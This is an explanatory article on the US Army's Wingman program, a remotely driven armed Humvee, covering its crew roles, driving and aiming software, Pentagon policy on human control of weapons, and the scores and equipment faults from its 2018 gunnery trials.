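# The US Army's Wingman program: an armed robotic Humvee on the gunnery range

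## What was Wingman, and what was it meant to prove?

Wingman was a US Army research program in which soldiers riding in one Humvee, the Army's standard light truck, remotely drove a second Humvee and fired its gun. Army engineers began the work in 2014, and the Pentagon took it on as a joint demonstration in 2017. The immediate goal was to get the pair of vehicles through the live-fire test that ordinary vehicle crews have to pass.

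The unmanned vehicle, or robotic Humvee, was an M1097 with a 7.62 mm gun on a remote weapon station, a powered mount with cameras that a gunner can aim and fire from somewhere else. The manned vehicle, or command Humvee, was an M1151 and carried five people. Udvare (2018), in *Wingman is first step toward weaponized robotics*, described their jobs for readers of the Army's acquisition magazine:

- the driver of the command Humvee itself, in front;
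- the vehicle commander, in the other front seat;
- the robot's driver, in the rear, whom Army papers call the robotic vehicle operator;
- the robot's gunner, also in the rear, who controlled the gun on the other vehicle;
- a soldier in the roof hatch with an ordinary machine gun and the LRAS3, a long-range scout sight, who found targets and sent their coordinates to the robotic Humvee.

Two of the five crew members worked only on the robot, while the commander and the soldier in the hatch had to think about both vehicles. The job in the hatch changed slightly over time. Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues (2019), in *US Army Wingman Joint Capability Technology Demonstration (JCTD)*, list that person only as the sight operator. Their report for the Army Research Laboratory (ARL) covers October 2018, when soldiers and marines first operated Wingman. An engineer from the program still drove the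 command Humvee, and each military crew filled the other four seats.

### From a 2014 experiment to a joint program

The name comes from military aviation. According to DSIAC's *Army Floats Plan for Autonomous "Wingmen"*, Army planners had talked about robotic wingmen on the ground for several years before they drafted a plan for them. People in industry had the idea too. *Robotic Wingman* (Lane, Antenori and Dallas, 2010) proposed combining control software from SAIC, sensors and fire control from Raytheon, and autonomous behaviours from SoarTech.

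The Army's own program started when two of its research centres, TARDEC and ARDEC, mounted a lightweight remote weapon station on a robotic Humvee. TARDEC, the tank and automotive centre in Michigan, supplied the Humvee, and ARDEC, the armaments centre, supplied the weapon station. They wanted to find out whether the armed vehicle could earn certification on the Army's crew gunnery course. Both Udvare and *Outcomes from the First Wingman Software-in-the-Loop Integration Event* (Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues, 2017) date the start to 2014. C4ISRNET's *This robotic Humvee can take point* (2018) wrongly dates it to the month before the article was published. Udvare, who was the project's deputy chief, wrote that the initial experiments had met with "limited success" but gave no scores.

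Wingman was not the Army's first armed and unmanned ground vehicle, although the magazine's introduction to Udvare's article said it was. The Army had sent three gun-carrying SWORDS robots to Iraq in 2007. According to Magnuson, in *Unpacking the idea of armed ground robots*, the battlefield commander kept them in fixed positions under sandbags. AFCEA, a defence communications association, also reports that they served only in static defence. Wingman could still become the first robotic vehicle certified on the crew gunnery course, which Udvare described as something the program planned to do.

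In 2016 the Naval Surface Warfare Center's Dahlgren division joined the project, and three years of funding came with it. The following year the project became a Joint Capability Technology Demonstration (JCTD), a Pentagon-funded effort in which several military organisations build and test a prototype before anyone decides whether to buy it. The funding was $20 million over three years, according to the U.S. Army news story *Wingman program developing armed robotic vehicles to be controlled by Soldiers*. By comparison, the Pentagon's entire budget line for such demonstrations was about $148 million in fiscal 2017 alone.

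That figure is from the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2017), which also describes what a JCTD should deliver. Teams get two to four years to demonstrate a capability. One measure of success is a military utility assessment, which tests whether the capability is useful to troops. Sixteen JCTDs finished in fiscal 2016: seven fed into regular acquisition programs, seven left working prototypes with forces in the field, and two went back to the laboratories for more study. A demonstration can also succeed indirectly, by informing later research or requirements, and that is closest to what Udvare had in mind. He called the Humvee prototype a "surrogate" for future unmanned weapon systems.

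Each partner brought a piece that it had already been developing:

- TARDEC led the program and supplied the Robotic Technology Kernel, the software that drove the robotic Humvee.
- ARDEC supplied the weapon station, which could take either an M240B machine gun or a Gatling-style minigun. It was also preparing a replacement for the M240B, an electrically driven gun of the same calibre that the crew could load and clear remotely.
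- Dahlgren supplied the Autonomous Remote Engagement System, software that detected and tracked targets and kept the gun pointed at them.
- ARL studied how the human crew worked with the machine, and joined TARDEC and Dahlgren in building a simulator that ran the real vehicle software on a virtual range.

The replacement gun mattered more than it would have on a manned vehicle, where a soldier inside can usually reach a jammed weapon. "Obviously if you're a kilometer away from your vehicle, jams are not good," Udvare told the U.S. Army news service.

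Sources disagree about who developed the touchscreen displays in the command Humvee. Udvare wrote that TARDEC developed them in-house. Schaefer and colleagues' 2017 report and *US Army Robotic Wingman Simulation* (Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues, 2018) both name the contractor DCS Corp as the developer. Their version is more likely because a DCS employee co-authored both, though TARDEC may well have directed the work.

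The programme's schedule shifted. Army slides from 2017, published by the NDIA, a defence industry association, listed a first phase at Fort Benning, Georgia, in August of that year and a second phase on the M113, a tracked armoured carrier. By early 2018 the engineers hoped to certify the Humvees in daytime operations that May, at Fort Benning or at Grayling in Michigan, and to hand them to soldiers and marines in October. The utility assessment was to follow between 2019 and 2020 at an Army national training centre or an equivalent site.

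### Why send a machine first

The military argument starts with the unit that meets the enemy first. According to Udvare, that unit discovers the obstacles, takes the heaviest casualties and often becomes too caught up in the fight to pull away. Everyone behind it then loses freedom to move, because the commander has to support or rescue the people in front.

If an unmanned vehicle takes that position, the commander still learns where the enemy is without committing the manned vehicles. If the enemy destroys the robot, nobody has to go forward under fire to pull out the wounded. Udvare also expected that robots would let commanders spread their manned vehicles more widely without leaving gaps for an enemy to exploit. In the near term, he thought special forces might send a robot into a contested place instead of soldiers. He argued that other states and armed groups were also working on lethal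 ground robots, which could raise the already high death rate among American scouts.

Schaefer and colleagues put the communication range between the two Humvees at about one kilometre, so the demonstrator's soldiers could not have been far from the fight. That distance is useful protection against rifles but much less so against a tank gun or artillery. A fielded system might have had a better radio.

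The manpower argument was weaker. Udvare wanted unmanned vehicles to fight ahead of or beside manned ones "without increasing manpower requirements", yet the demonstrator used two full-time operators for a single robot, plus much of the attention of two other people. In its 2017 report, the ARL team anticipated one manned vehicle working with several robots, and Udvare suggested that by 2035 one soldier might manage several ground vehicles and aircraft at once. Any saving in people depended on this later shift to several robots, which could not be tested with one command Humvee and one robot.

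Udvare used chess to argue for keeping soldiers involved. The computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but in 2005 two amateurs using three personal computers won a tournament against grandmasters and supercomputers. He said the Army's autonomous systems were worse at their tasks than Deep Blue had been at chess, with gaps in perception and cognition, so he wanted to pair a soldier's judgement with a machine's speed and precision. The analogy is limited because a chess player sees the whole board, whereas Wingman's gunner saw the battlefield through a remote camera connected by radio.

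### Table VI

The program chose Scout Gunnery Table VI as its test. The Army trains vehicle crews through a numbered series of exercises, called tables, each of which sets the task, the number and type of targets, and the ammunition. Crews do an early table in a simulator, then move to the range and work up to Table VI, which qualifies them. A crew and its vehicle must generally pass Table VI every year before they can join larger live-fire training or deploy.

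On Table VI, a crew fights ten engagements against 16 stationary and moving targets, which range from infantry silhouettes to the outlines of armoured vehicles. Some engagements are defensive, with the crew firing from a position it holds, and others are offensive, normally with the vehicle moving. The full standard covers daylight and limited visibility. Each engagement is worth up to 100 points, and the crew needs 700 of the 1,000 available to pass.

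Evaluators expose the targets for 50 seconds, and the crew has to find and destroy them in that time. The score reflects whether the crew hit the targets, how quickly it hit them and how well its members communicated. It also depends on whether the crew was attacking or defending, and on the type, posture and range of the threat. Evaluators deduct points for safety violations and for smaller mistakes in responding to commands. On a real range they do all this by watching, with a stopwatch and paper, according to a 2018 report by Schaefer and colleagues. Fifty seconds is fairly generous by combat standards. One comment from the October 2018 crews was that "most firefights are over in 10s".

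Correct spoken commands matter because the Army teaches gunnery as a fixed sequence. Someone detects a possible target, the crew identifies whether it is a threat and decides whether to shoot, the gunner engages it, and the crew assesses the effect. One kind of command starts the firing, a second continues it against the same target, and a third shifts the crew to a different target within the same engagement. Crews use the third kind regularly because there are 16 targets in ten engagements, so some engagements have more than one.

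In an ordinary crew, the people who carry out these steps are all in the same vehicle as the gun. Wingman split the steps across two vehicles. The soldier in the hatch of the command Humvee might detect a target, but the robot's gunner then had to find it from a different position, through a camera on the robotic Humvee. The crew still had to complete every step within the 50 seconds.

The Army had no rules for scoring such a crew. Schaefer and colleagues wrote in 2017 that its training circular on crew gunnery contained no guidelines for a manned vehicle and a robot working together. The evaluators borrowed the closest existing procedure, for a machine gun on a remote weapon station, and were still using it in October 2018. This was sensible because the gunner aims through a screen in both cases. But those rules assume that the gunner rides in the vehicle carrying the gun, whereas Wingman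 had a long radio link between the trigger and the weapon.

Using an existing test let the Army compare the robot with manned crews. Those crews take Table VI all the time, so the Army already had plenty of data on how they perform, as a photo caption in the U.S. Army Acquisition Support Center's *On Its Own* (2018) points out. Any gunnery instructor would also know how to interpret a score of 650 or 750 for the robot. If the engineers had designed a new test for the robot, they would have been setting the standard for judging their own work.

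Udvare told the U.S. Army news service that the course "may not show all of our flaws" and might not exercise everything the vehicles could do, but that it gave the team somewhere to begin. A crew that scores 700 has shown that it can find silhouettes, talk clearly and hit what it aims at in time. However, the silhouettes do not shoot back or jam radios, and the evaluators decide when they appear. Passing Table VI therefore could not show that sending a robot ahead would save lives or give a commander more room to manoeuvre, which were the reasons for building Wingman. The program would have needed something closer to the utility assessment planned for 2019 or 2020 to show that.

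## How did the robot drive and aim, and who decided to fire?

The robotic Humvee used separate software for driving and aiming, and a different person in the command Humvee supervised each. The gunner, not the software, fired the gun by pulling a trigger after the commander had authorised the shot.

### Driving

The Army owns the Robotic Technology Kernel (RTK), the robotic Humvee's driving software, and uses it in several robot programs, so an improvement made for one can go into the others.

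According to Udvare, RTK used lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser light, to help classify objects. It used stereo cameras, which get depth from two slightly different views, to help classify terrain. Separate driving cameras gave the human operator a view from the vehicle. The Humvee had two lidar units and two driving cameras. RTK used the lidar data to build a cost map, which represents the nearby ground and assigns high values to obstacles. The engineers had to filter out laser reflections from the Humvee's own bodywork so that RTK would not treat the vehicle as an obstacle.

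The operator could drive in two ways. In teleoperation, the operator watched the driving cameras and steered with a game controller. In waypoint following, the operator touched points on an aerial map and RTK drove the vehicle along them. The U.S. Army news story that described the Humvee as driving autonomously was referring to the second mode, where a person still chose where the vehicle went. Schaefer and colleagues expected operators to switch modes during a mission, but worried about them doing so for bad reasons, such as stress, fatigue or lost trust in the machine.

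Waypoint following had a complication. The map offered two kinds of point, and each kind called up a different route planner:

- "Waypoints" used an exploratory planner, which could work with a few widely spaced points and find its own way between them.
- "Goal points" used a route-following planner, which needed points close together and kept to the path they marked out.

An operator could send the Humvee to the far side of a field by placing one waypoint there and letting the exploratory planner find the way. With the route-following planner, the operator would have to place a series of goal points across the field. Wingman mainly used the route-following planner, which suits a gunnery range because the vehicle has to reach set firing positions and an armed robot should not take an unexpected path.

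RTK could not change planners partway through a route. If an operator mixed the two kinds of point, the system could not determine which planner to use. At a June 2018 workshop on the program's simulator, Schaefer and colleagues recommended a simple short-term fix, which was to have the display lock out one kind of point once the operator picked the other. This would prevent the error, but an operator who wanted tight control on a narrow track and more freedom on open ground would still have to choose one planner for the whole plan.

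### Aiming with a delayed picture

A gunner using a remote weapon station normally moves the gun by hand while watching video from its camera. A radio link delays both the video and the gunner's corrections. The gunner may keep moving the gun after it is already on target, because the video still shows it short.

In Mobility Engineering Technology's *Killer Robots*, which reprints an Army story, Robert Testa, technical lead for remote weapons at ARDEC's Picatinny Arsenal, said that people start to notice a delay at about 250 milliseconds. His team wanted to keep video delay below that, but this was a goal for remote weapons in general, not a measurement from Wingman. In a quarter of a second, someone running at four metres per second moves a metre, and a gun firing ten rounds per second fires two or three. Testa pointed out that drone operators can tolerate longer satellite delays because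 their missiles have guidance, whereas a machine gun fires "dumb bullets".

The Autonomous Remote Engagement System (ARES) was supposed to deal with this by moving the aiming corrections onto the robotic Humvee. The camera, the computer and the gun's motors were all on the same vehicle, so ARES could keep the gun on a moving target without waiting for the radio. It had four main functions:

- It detected possible targets in the gun camera's video, using machine learning, and drew red boxes around them on the gunner's screen.
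- It tracked the target that the gunner selected.
- It turned the gun towards a position supplied by another sensor, which the Army calls slew-to-cue.
- It applied a ballistic solution, meaning that it adjusted the aim to allow for the bullet's flight to the target.

ARES could remove the delay only from aiming. The trigger command still had to cross the radio link, and the gunner still had to judge from a delayed picture whether to fire. If a civilian stepped in front of the target, good tracking would not help the gunner see that person sooner.

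The Navy had tried parts of the system elsewhere. In fiscal 2016, ARES used daytime video to detect and track people from a stationary manned platform. In 2018, according to NSWC Dahlgren Division (2021), its engineers demonstrated an automated weapon on an unmanned boat beyond the operator's line of sight, with little dependence on a datalink. These demonstrations support the basic idea, but neither involved an unmanned Humvee on rough ground.

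To turn the gun towards a recognised target during slew-to-cue, ARES also needed the target's position, the robotic Humvee's position and the direction the Humvee was facing. RTK supplied the last two. An error of one degree puts the aim almost nine metres to the side at a range of 500 metres.

In June 2018 the gun was still consistently turning to a point offset from the target. A week before the simulator workshop, engineers working on the real hardware at Dahlgren had debugged the positioning system and added a manual offset to the displays. A manual offset is a reasonable workaround if the error stays constant, but it is less useful if the error changes as the vehicle moves. Engineers also had to tune ARES separately for each gun mount, even for two mounts of the same model, because the motors did not respond identically.

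### One engagement from start to finish

The crew coordinated all this through the Warfighter Machine Interface (WMI), a set of touchscreen displays for the commander, the robot's driver and the robot's gunner. All three could see a shared map. The map and driving cameras took up most of the driver's display, while the weapon video and controls took up most of the gunner's. If the radio link failed, a large red X covered the vehicle's icon. A red tint also appeared over frozen video, which can look live when it shows an empty field.

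With everything working as designed, an engagement began at the LRAS3 scout sight in the command Humvee's hatch and went like this:

| Step | Who or what acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person: LRAS3 operator | Finds a target, points the sight at it and presses the laser rangefinder button |
| 2 | Software: LRAS3 and WMI | Calculates the target's position and adds a mark to the map |
| 3 | Person: commander | Labels the mark, for example as hostile or friendly, and assigns the target to the gunner |
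| 4 | Person: gunner | Tells the gun to turn towards the mark |
| 5 | Software: ARES | Turns the gun and highlights possible targets in its video |
| 6 | People: gunner and commander | Use the video to confirm what the target is |
| 7 | Person: gunner | Selects the target for tracking |
| 8 | Software: ARES | Keeps the gun on the target and applies the ballistic solution |
| 9 | Person: commander | Authorises the engagement |
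| 10 | Person: gunner | Adjusts the aim if necessary and pulls the trigger |

This was the intended process, but on the range in October 2018 the crews had to aim by hand because the ARES aiming functions were not active on the real vehicle.

The LRAS3 measured where an object was but did not label it as friend or enemy, so in the third step the commander had to do that through several menus, which also offered fields for the object's type, size, activity and condition. The course exposed targets for only 50 seconds, so time spent in the menus left less time to fire.

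The way the commander passed targets to the gunner changed during development. In an earlier version, the commander selected a target and the gunner received a message with buttons to accept or reject it. The gun turned only after the gunner accepted. The team removed the buttons before the June 2018 workshop. It also tried a row of numbered diamonds across the gunner's screen, with number one always showing the newest target, but dropped them because gunners could easily lose track of the target they were supposed to engage.

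Testing at the workshop exposed what Schaefer and colleagues called a critical safety issue. In a simulated exercise, the commander tried to edit the map entry for one target while the gunner was aiming at another. When the commander pressed the edit icon, the software treated it as a slew-to-cue command and turned the gun during firing. On a real range, that could have sent live rounds in a direction neither person intended.

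The old accept step might have stopped this, but the workshop report does not test that. The report concludes that only the gunner should control slew-to-cue. According to Schaefer and colleagues, only the gunner could turn the weapon at the October 2018 event. The commander could watch the video from both the gun and the LRAS3.

### Two different ideas of human control

Wingman's software did not fire the gun after a person approved a target. Firing on approval was the plan for Supervised Autonomous Fire Technology (SAF-T), the Navy research program that produced ARES. Descriptions of ARES can give the impression that Wingman worked the same way, and the two arrangements are easy to confuse because Schaefer and colleagues described them within a few paragraphs of each other in their 2017 report.

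Under the SAF-T plan, software would find a target, track it and calculate how to hit it. A person would look at the imagery and approve the target, and the software would then fire. The software would hold fire if it lost track of the target or if firing would endanger people who were not hostile. If conditions became suitable again, it would need a new approval before it could shoot. The plan also allowed a person to approve an engagement for a future time.

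In Wingman, the commander authorised the engagement and the gunner pulled the trigger, so people both decided about the target and chose when to fire. SAF-T also puts a person between detection and firing, but that person only decides about the target, and software chooses when to fire.

One argument for the SAF-T approach is that software on the vehicle can fire as soon as the gun lines up with the target, whereas a distant gunner has to react to delayed video and send a trigger command back by radio. The program's developers wanted people to concentrate on whether to engage and leave the details of aiming and firing to the machine.

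Software can hold fire when a civilian appears only if it recognises that a civilian has appeared. Testa said in the Mobility Engineering Technology reprint that engineers could "easily" make existing remote weapons aim and engage on their own, but that current sensors and processors offered "little or no assurance" about what they would hit. This is a good reason to keep the human trigger pull despite the delay. Wingman's designers kept it by choice, since engineers could already make a computer fire a gun.

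Udvare said that there would "always" be a soldier in the loop "for the foreseeable future", which leaves the longer term open. A soldier could be in the loop under either arrangement, so the phrase is too vague to establish who fires, and the trigger pull is more informative.

### What the Pentagon's rules required

Udvare wrote in January 2018 that the prototype complied with Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. He did not explain how the program had checked this.

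The version then in force dated from November 2012. It required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It did not require a human to pull every trigger. The directive distinguished between two kinds of system:

- An autonomous weapon could select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone had activated it. Most such weapons that used lethal force against people needed approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding.
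- A semi-autonomous weapon engaged only targets that a human operator had selected. Software could still help find targets, track them and even time the shot.

Wingman's intended process fits the second description because people both selected the target and fired. SAF-T's plan would probably have fitted it too, as long as a person actually selected each target. Wingman's requirement that a person fire was therefore stricter than the directive's basic definition.

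Besides covering who selects a target, the directive called for rigorous testing and for designs that minimised failures leading to unintended engagements or loss of control. If an unmanned semi-autonomous weapon lost communications, it must not select and engage new targets on its own. A human trigger helps with that last rule, but it does not by itself prevent a gun from swinging when a commander edits a map, a fault the team found five months after Udvare's article appeared. The fault does not prove that the program broke the directive, since testing is meant to find such faults, but it is a reason not to treat the compliance claim as evidence that the controls were already safe.

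The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023 but kept the human judgment standard and the basic distinction between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The revision updated the review process, created a working group to support it and added the department's ethical principles for AI. People continued to argue over the definitions. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, called for an update and wrote that there was still no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

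### Testing the software on a virtual range

The team found the edit-icon fault in the program's simulator, which ran the real vehicle software and so let them look for problems without using ammunition. The setup was complicated because it combined two simulation programs.

*Advancements Made to the Wingman Software-in-the-Loop (SIL) Simulation* (Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues, 2017) explains why the team used ANVEL to simulate driving and Unity to simulate shooting. ANVEL simulated a robotic vehicle's movement and sensors well, but adding gunfire would have taken extensive work. Unity, a commercial game engine, could produce realistic gun-camera video and simulate wind, bullets and targets, but it lacked the necessary robot sensors. ANVEL sent the vehicle's position to Unity through RTK and then ARES.

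The two virtual worlds therefore had to match. Otherwise, RTK could steer around a tree in ANVEL while the driver watched the vehicle go straight through it in Unity. At the June 2018 workshop, the ground heights in the two programs differed by about 30 metres. The team had earlier locked the vehicle to the ground in Unity so that it would not appear to float, which hid the error until the testers tried to aim at positions supplied by the LRAS3.

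Some faults occurred only in the simulator. If RTK was not running properly, the simulated throttle defaulted to 100 and the vehicle drove off at full speed. The vehicle in Unity also suddenly rotated after standing still for too long, then corrected itself when it moved again, and the team did not know why. The simulator still used a model of the MRZR, a much smaller vehicle than the Humvee, so good driving in the simulator was limited evidence of how the real robot would handle.

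At the June 2018 workshop, another fault let the gunner's controls move the simulated vehicle. The real gunner's handle was unavailable, so the team connected an ordinary computer joystick in its place. Some of its buttons sent commands to the robot driver's station, and the vehicle drove forward when the gunner pressed them. The engineers wrote a new script to remap the controls, which Schaefer and colleagues said would guarantee that the gunner could never affect the driving. The fault came from the substitute joystick's setup, so it is not evidence that the handle in the real command Humvee could do the same.

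## Did it pass the gunnery test?

No public report shows that Wingman ever passed Table VI. The closest public result is from October 2018, when a crew of soldiers scored 563 out of a possible 700 in live fire. They fought only seven of the full test's ten engagements, all in daytime, and the robotic Humvee stood still whenever its gun was loaded. The Army may have run other tests without publishing the scores.

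### Demonstrations in 2017

The Army demonstrated armed robotic wingmen at two events in the summer of 2017, and only one used the Humvee. At Northern Strike, a National Guard exercise at Camp Grayling in Michigan, the armed robot was an M113 armoured carrier with an M240 machine gun. Its crew controlled it from an M577 command post vehicle, according to Machi's *Armed Robotic Wingmen Take Part in Exercise*. TARDEC wanted a varied group of soldiers to try the idea there, so the exercise is not evidence about Humvee gunnery.

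The robotic Humvee appeared at Fort Benning on 22 August. Defense News' *US Army tackles teaming robots and ground forces on battlefield* (2017) reports that it drove ahead of the manned Humvees, took target positions from the LRAS3 scout sight behind it and fired on the targets. Then its M240 jammed, and a safety team had to go out to clear it. An announcer told the crowd that technical problems were to be expected when pairing experimental systems with old equipment. Robert Sadowski, TARDEC's robotics chief, said that in two to five years such robots would go to the National Training Center and work at "a much closer to real tempo".

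ARDEC proposed its electrically driven gun as a remedy for the jams. The M240 uses gas from each shot to work its mechanism, so a bad round can stop it, whereas a motor can keep the mechanism turning. According to the U.S. Army news story, the new gun "does not jam" as the gas-driven one did. In the same story, Udvare said only that jams were "greatly reduced".

Later that year the robotic Humvee drove "semiautonomously" through a Table VI course at Fort Benning. The evidence is a photo caption from the U.S. Army Acquisition Support Center, which gives no score. C4ISRNET then reported that TARDEC and ARDEC had "collaborated to see if" a robotic Humvee could do the course. A reader could easily take that wording to mean the test was finished.

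### Camp Grayling, May 2018

The engineers held an event at Camp Grayling in May 2018, the month they had hoped to certify the vehicles. Schaefer and colleagues call it a "gunnery evaluation event" in their report on the June simulator workshop, but they give no scores and don't mention certification.

The driving cameras had not been showing up on newer versions of the touchscreen displays, and the engineers fixed this at Grayling by removing the spaces from the video streams' names. They also put in a temporary fix for a fault that kept the vehicle from carrying out a loaded waypoint plan. Such repairs don't rule out a good result on the range. But in the workshop report, published in November 2018, Schaefer and colleagues still described a successful qualification, by day and in limited visibility, as the main outcome the program was meant to demonstrate. That wording would be odd if the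 vehicles had already qualified in May.

### The October 2018 trial

The best public evidence comes from 22 to 26 October 2018, when a crew of four soldiers and a crew of four marines took Wingman onto Carmouche Range at Fort Benning.

Both crews were unusually experienced. The soldiers were cavalry scouts from a brigade that runs training courses for scouts and armour officers. The marines taught combat skills, specialised in machine guns and had all deployed to Iraq or Afghanistan. Schaefer and colleagues write that the soldiers had all qualified on "Table IV" before. They probably mean Table VI, because they also label the trial's Table VI scores "Table IV".

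On Monday the crews had classroom lessons, practised in the simulator and did one dry run each. On Tuesday they watched the engineers give a live-fire demonstration and then fired live rounds themselves. According to the report's schedule, the crews' first live run came a day before their first blank run, although the report describes a progression from dry fire to blanks to live rounds.

In dry and blank runs, no bullet had to reach a target. An engagement ended when the commander judged that the gunner had hit. A high score therefore showed that the crew had worked quickly and followed the procedure, but it gave little indication of where live rounds would have gone.

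Shooting mattered more than driving in the live-fire runs. A safety memo from the Army Test and Evaluation Command barred live fire on the move, so the team chocked the robotic Humvee's wheels while the gun was loaded. Evaluators treated offensive engagements as traffic control points, where the vehicle stays still, but still scored them with offensive timing.

The gunners aimed by hand throughout. Slew-to-cue worked in the simulator, and both crews found it so helpful that they asked for it on the real vehicle. On the vehicle, it had a problem with elevation and pointed the gun inaccurately, so the engineers advised against using it. The trial therefore left out most of the aiming software that was supposed to make Wingman more than a remote-controlled gun.

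These are the crews' total scores out of 700. The numbers in brackets are the engagements, out of seven, that Schaefer and colleagues counted as qualifying:

| Date | Type of run | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 October | Dry | 519 (4) | 477 (3) |
| 23 October | Live, stationary | 306 (3) | 178 (2) |
| 24 October | Blank | 655 (7) | 543 (5) |
| 24 October | Dry | 672 (7) | 516 (4) |
| 24 October | Dry | 683 (7) | 601 (6) |
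| 25 October | Dry | 677 (7) | 579 (6) |
| 25 October | Live, stationary | 563 (4) | 327 (2) |

The engineers, who knew the system far better than the soldiers did, scored 556 in their live demonstration on 23 October, with five qualifying engagements. The soldiers scored seven points higher two days later, so lack of practice cannot be the whole reason that live scores stayed below 600.

The table's count of qualifying engagements for the soldiers' last live run looks wrong. The October report counts four, but five engagements scored above 70 (100, 73, 87, 100 and 100). An engagement qualifies at 70 points or more, according to *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022), a paper on a later Army trial. The October report's counts for every other run fit this rule, so the four is most likely a mistake.

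### How far short of a pass

No crew reached Table VI's pass mark of 700, even without ammunition. A perfect score on the seven engagements would have reached it, but would not have qualified a crew, because the crews fought only by day and never fired live rounds on the move.

Applying the same 70 percent standard to the shorter course gives a fairer pass mark of 490 points. The soldiers' second live run and the engineers' demonstration both reached that mark, while both of the marines' live runs fell far short. This suggests that a good crew had some chance of passing a daytime test with the robot parked, though two runs are limited evidence.

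The crews averaged 590.5 in their eight dry runs and 343.5 in their four live ones. That overstates the difference, partly because the first live runs came so early in the week. The scores for each live engagement show another reason:

| Live run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers, 23 October | 50 | 86 | 100 | 50 | 90 | 100 | 80 |
| Soldiers, 23 October | did not fire | did not fire | 80 | 47 | did not fire | 100 | 79 |
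| Marines, 23 October | did not fire | did not fire | 0 | 0 | did not fire | 78 | 100 |
| Soldiers, 25 October | 50 | 53 | 100 | 73 | 87 | 100 | 100 |
| Marines, 25 October | 50 | 47 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 80 | 100 |

On 23 October both crews failed to fire in the same three engagements. Schaefer and colleagues do not explain why, and their fault log has no entries for those engagements. Two crews are unlikely to have failed independently in the same places, so the cause may have been the range or the schedule. Excluding those six engagements raises the live average from 49 points per engagement to 62, compared with a dry average of 84.

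The cleanest comparison is from Thursday 25 October, when each crew did a dry run and a live run after three days of practice. The soldiers scored 677 in the dry run and 563 in the live run, and the marines scored 579 and 327. Live fire was harder for both crews, even with the robot standing still.

Some engagements were also harder than others. Every live run qualified on the sixth and seventh engagements, and none qualified on the first. The marines did not qualify on any of the first five with live rounds. The report does not describe the targets in each engagement, so it is hard to tell whether distance, movement or something else made the early ones harder.

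### What went wrong

Of the crews' fourteen scored runs, only the soldiers' run with blank ammunition had no logged problem. Most of the problems were technical, but some were ordinary mistakes, such as when a marine commander had the robot park where its gun could not turn far enough left.

The gun misfired five times, three times with live rounds and twice with blanks. Schaefer and colleagues do not say whether it was the old M240B or the electrically driven replacement, so we can't tell from the misfires whether the proposed remedy worked. The laser rangefinding also went wrong in both crews' first live runs. A gunner with the wrong range will aim too high or too low.

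The marines lost the radio link to the robot during two dry runs. The second time, the operator could no longer drive it, and the unit that measured its motion also failed. The display showed that communications were down but not what the crew should do next. The driving software could support preset policies for a lost link, but Wingman was not using them.

Video faults may have directly lowered scores. During the third engagement of the marines' dry run on 25 October, the gunner's picture went completely blurry at full zoom, and the crew scored zero. They scored at least 89 on each of the other six engagements.

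The faults that matter most for safety all occurred on the last day of live fire:

- The gun jumped upwards on the soldiers' screen three times while the gunner was in the middle of pulling the trigger.
- The soldiers' gun fired at too high an angle, and the range called a ceasefire.
- The marines' gun kept firing after the gunner released the safety switch.
- Before the marines' first engagement, the operator reversed the robot with its controls at full sensitivity and nearly hit the safety vehicle.

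The third of these concerns Wingman's main safeguard, which was that a person fired the gun. That person also had to be able to stop it. The log does not record the cause or how many rounds the gun fired after the switch was released, so the fault could have been anything from a brief delay to a serious loss of control.

It is also unclear whether the soldiers' best score, 563, came from the run with the ceasefire. The log has two entries for a live run by the soldiers that day. One includes the ceasefire in the second engagement, and the other starts over, with a problem before the first engagement. The score table lists only one live run for them, so if the crew restarted after the ceasefire, the 563 may belong to the second attempt. The crews also repeated individual engagements after some faults during the week, and the report does not specify which attempts the evaluators scored.

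### Why the gun jumped

The engineers traced one kind of jump to a feature of the weapon station called surveillance mode. On the first day, the gun jumped this way three times when a gunner switched it to "fire", twice for the marines and once for the soldiers.

Crews normally disarmed the gun after every engagement, and even between two targets in the same engagement. To move the mount while the gun was disarmed, the gunner pressed a palm switch on the handle, which put the mount into surveillance mode. This mode raised the barrel but kept the camera at its existing elevation, which presumably let the gunner look at something without pointing the gun at it. When the gunner armed the gun again, the gun and camera moved, the picture jittered, and the gunner had to find the target again before the 50 seconds ran out.

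The mount was working as designed, but the developers had not expected crews to disarm it so often. They fixed the problem by disabling surveillance mode in the weapon station's firmware and planned to change the simulator to match.

That does not explain the jumps in the middle of a trigger pull, because the gun was already armed by then. A barrel still lowering from its raised position could have caused both the jumps and the high shot, but Schaefer and colleagues do not suggest this. They also do not say which day the engineers changed the firmware.

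### What the crews thought of it

Crew members said that losing the link to the robot damaged their trust in it, and that the gun's unreliability made them feel unsafe. These comments came from written feedback and group discussions among eight people, so they don't measure how much trust fell. But the crews felt confident with the displays after training, and nobody reported having too much information. The crews wanted more information, along with backup systems that would let them keep driving and firing after a failure.

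The gunners had the most to complain about. The arming switch was placed so that they had to use both hands or let go of the joystick. The handle was so sensitive that they struggled to hold the gun on a target. They had practised in the simulator with a gamepad that had different buttons. The weapon sight had no daytime camera. Long periods of aiming by hand also slowed the display down, as the engineers had seen in the simulator. The complaints were partly due to the absence of ARES, which was supposed to take over much of this work.

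The robot's driver, by contrast, often felt underused and could have taken on more tasks. In live runs, the chocked wheels must have contributed to this, since they left the driver nothing to drive during an engagement. The driver's light workload also suggests where a later design might cut a crew position. The crews asked for the LRAS3 operator to take over the commander's slow job of labelling targets, and the driver might have been another candidate.

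One gun still required five people, and the October trial brought the program no closer to Udvare's aim of adding no manpower. The crews also pointed out that the command Humvee could not effectively support soldiers who needed to get out and fight on foot, so the robot's operators took up space that a unit might want for other people.

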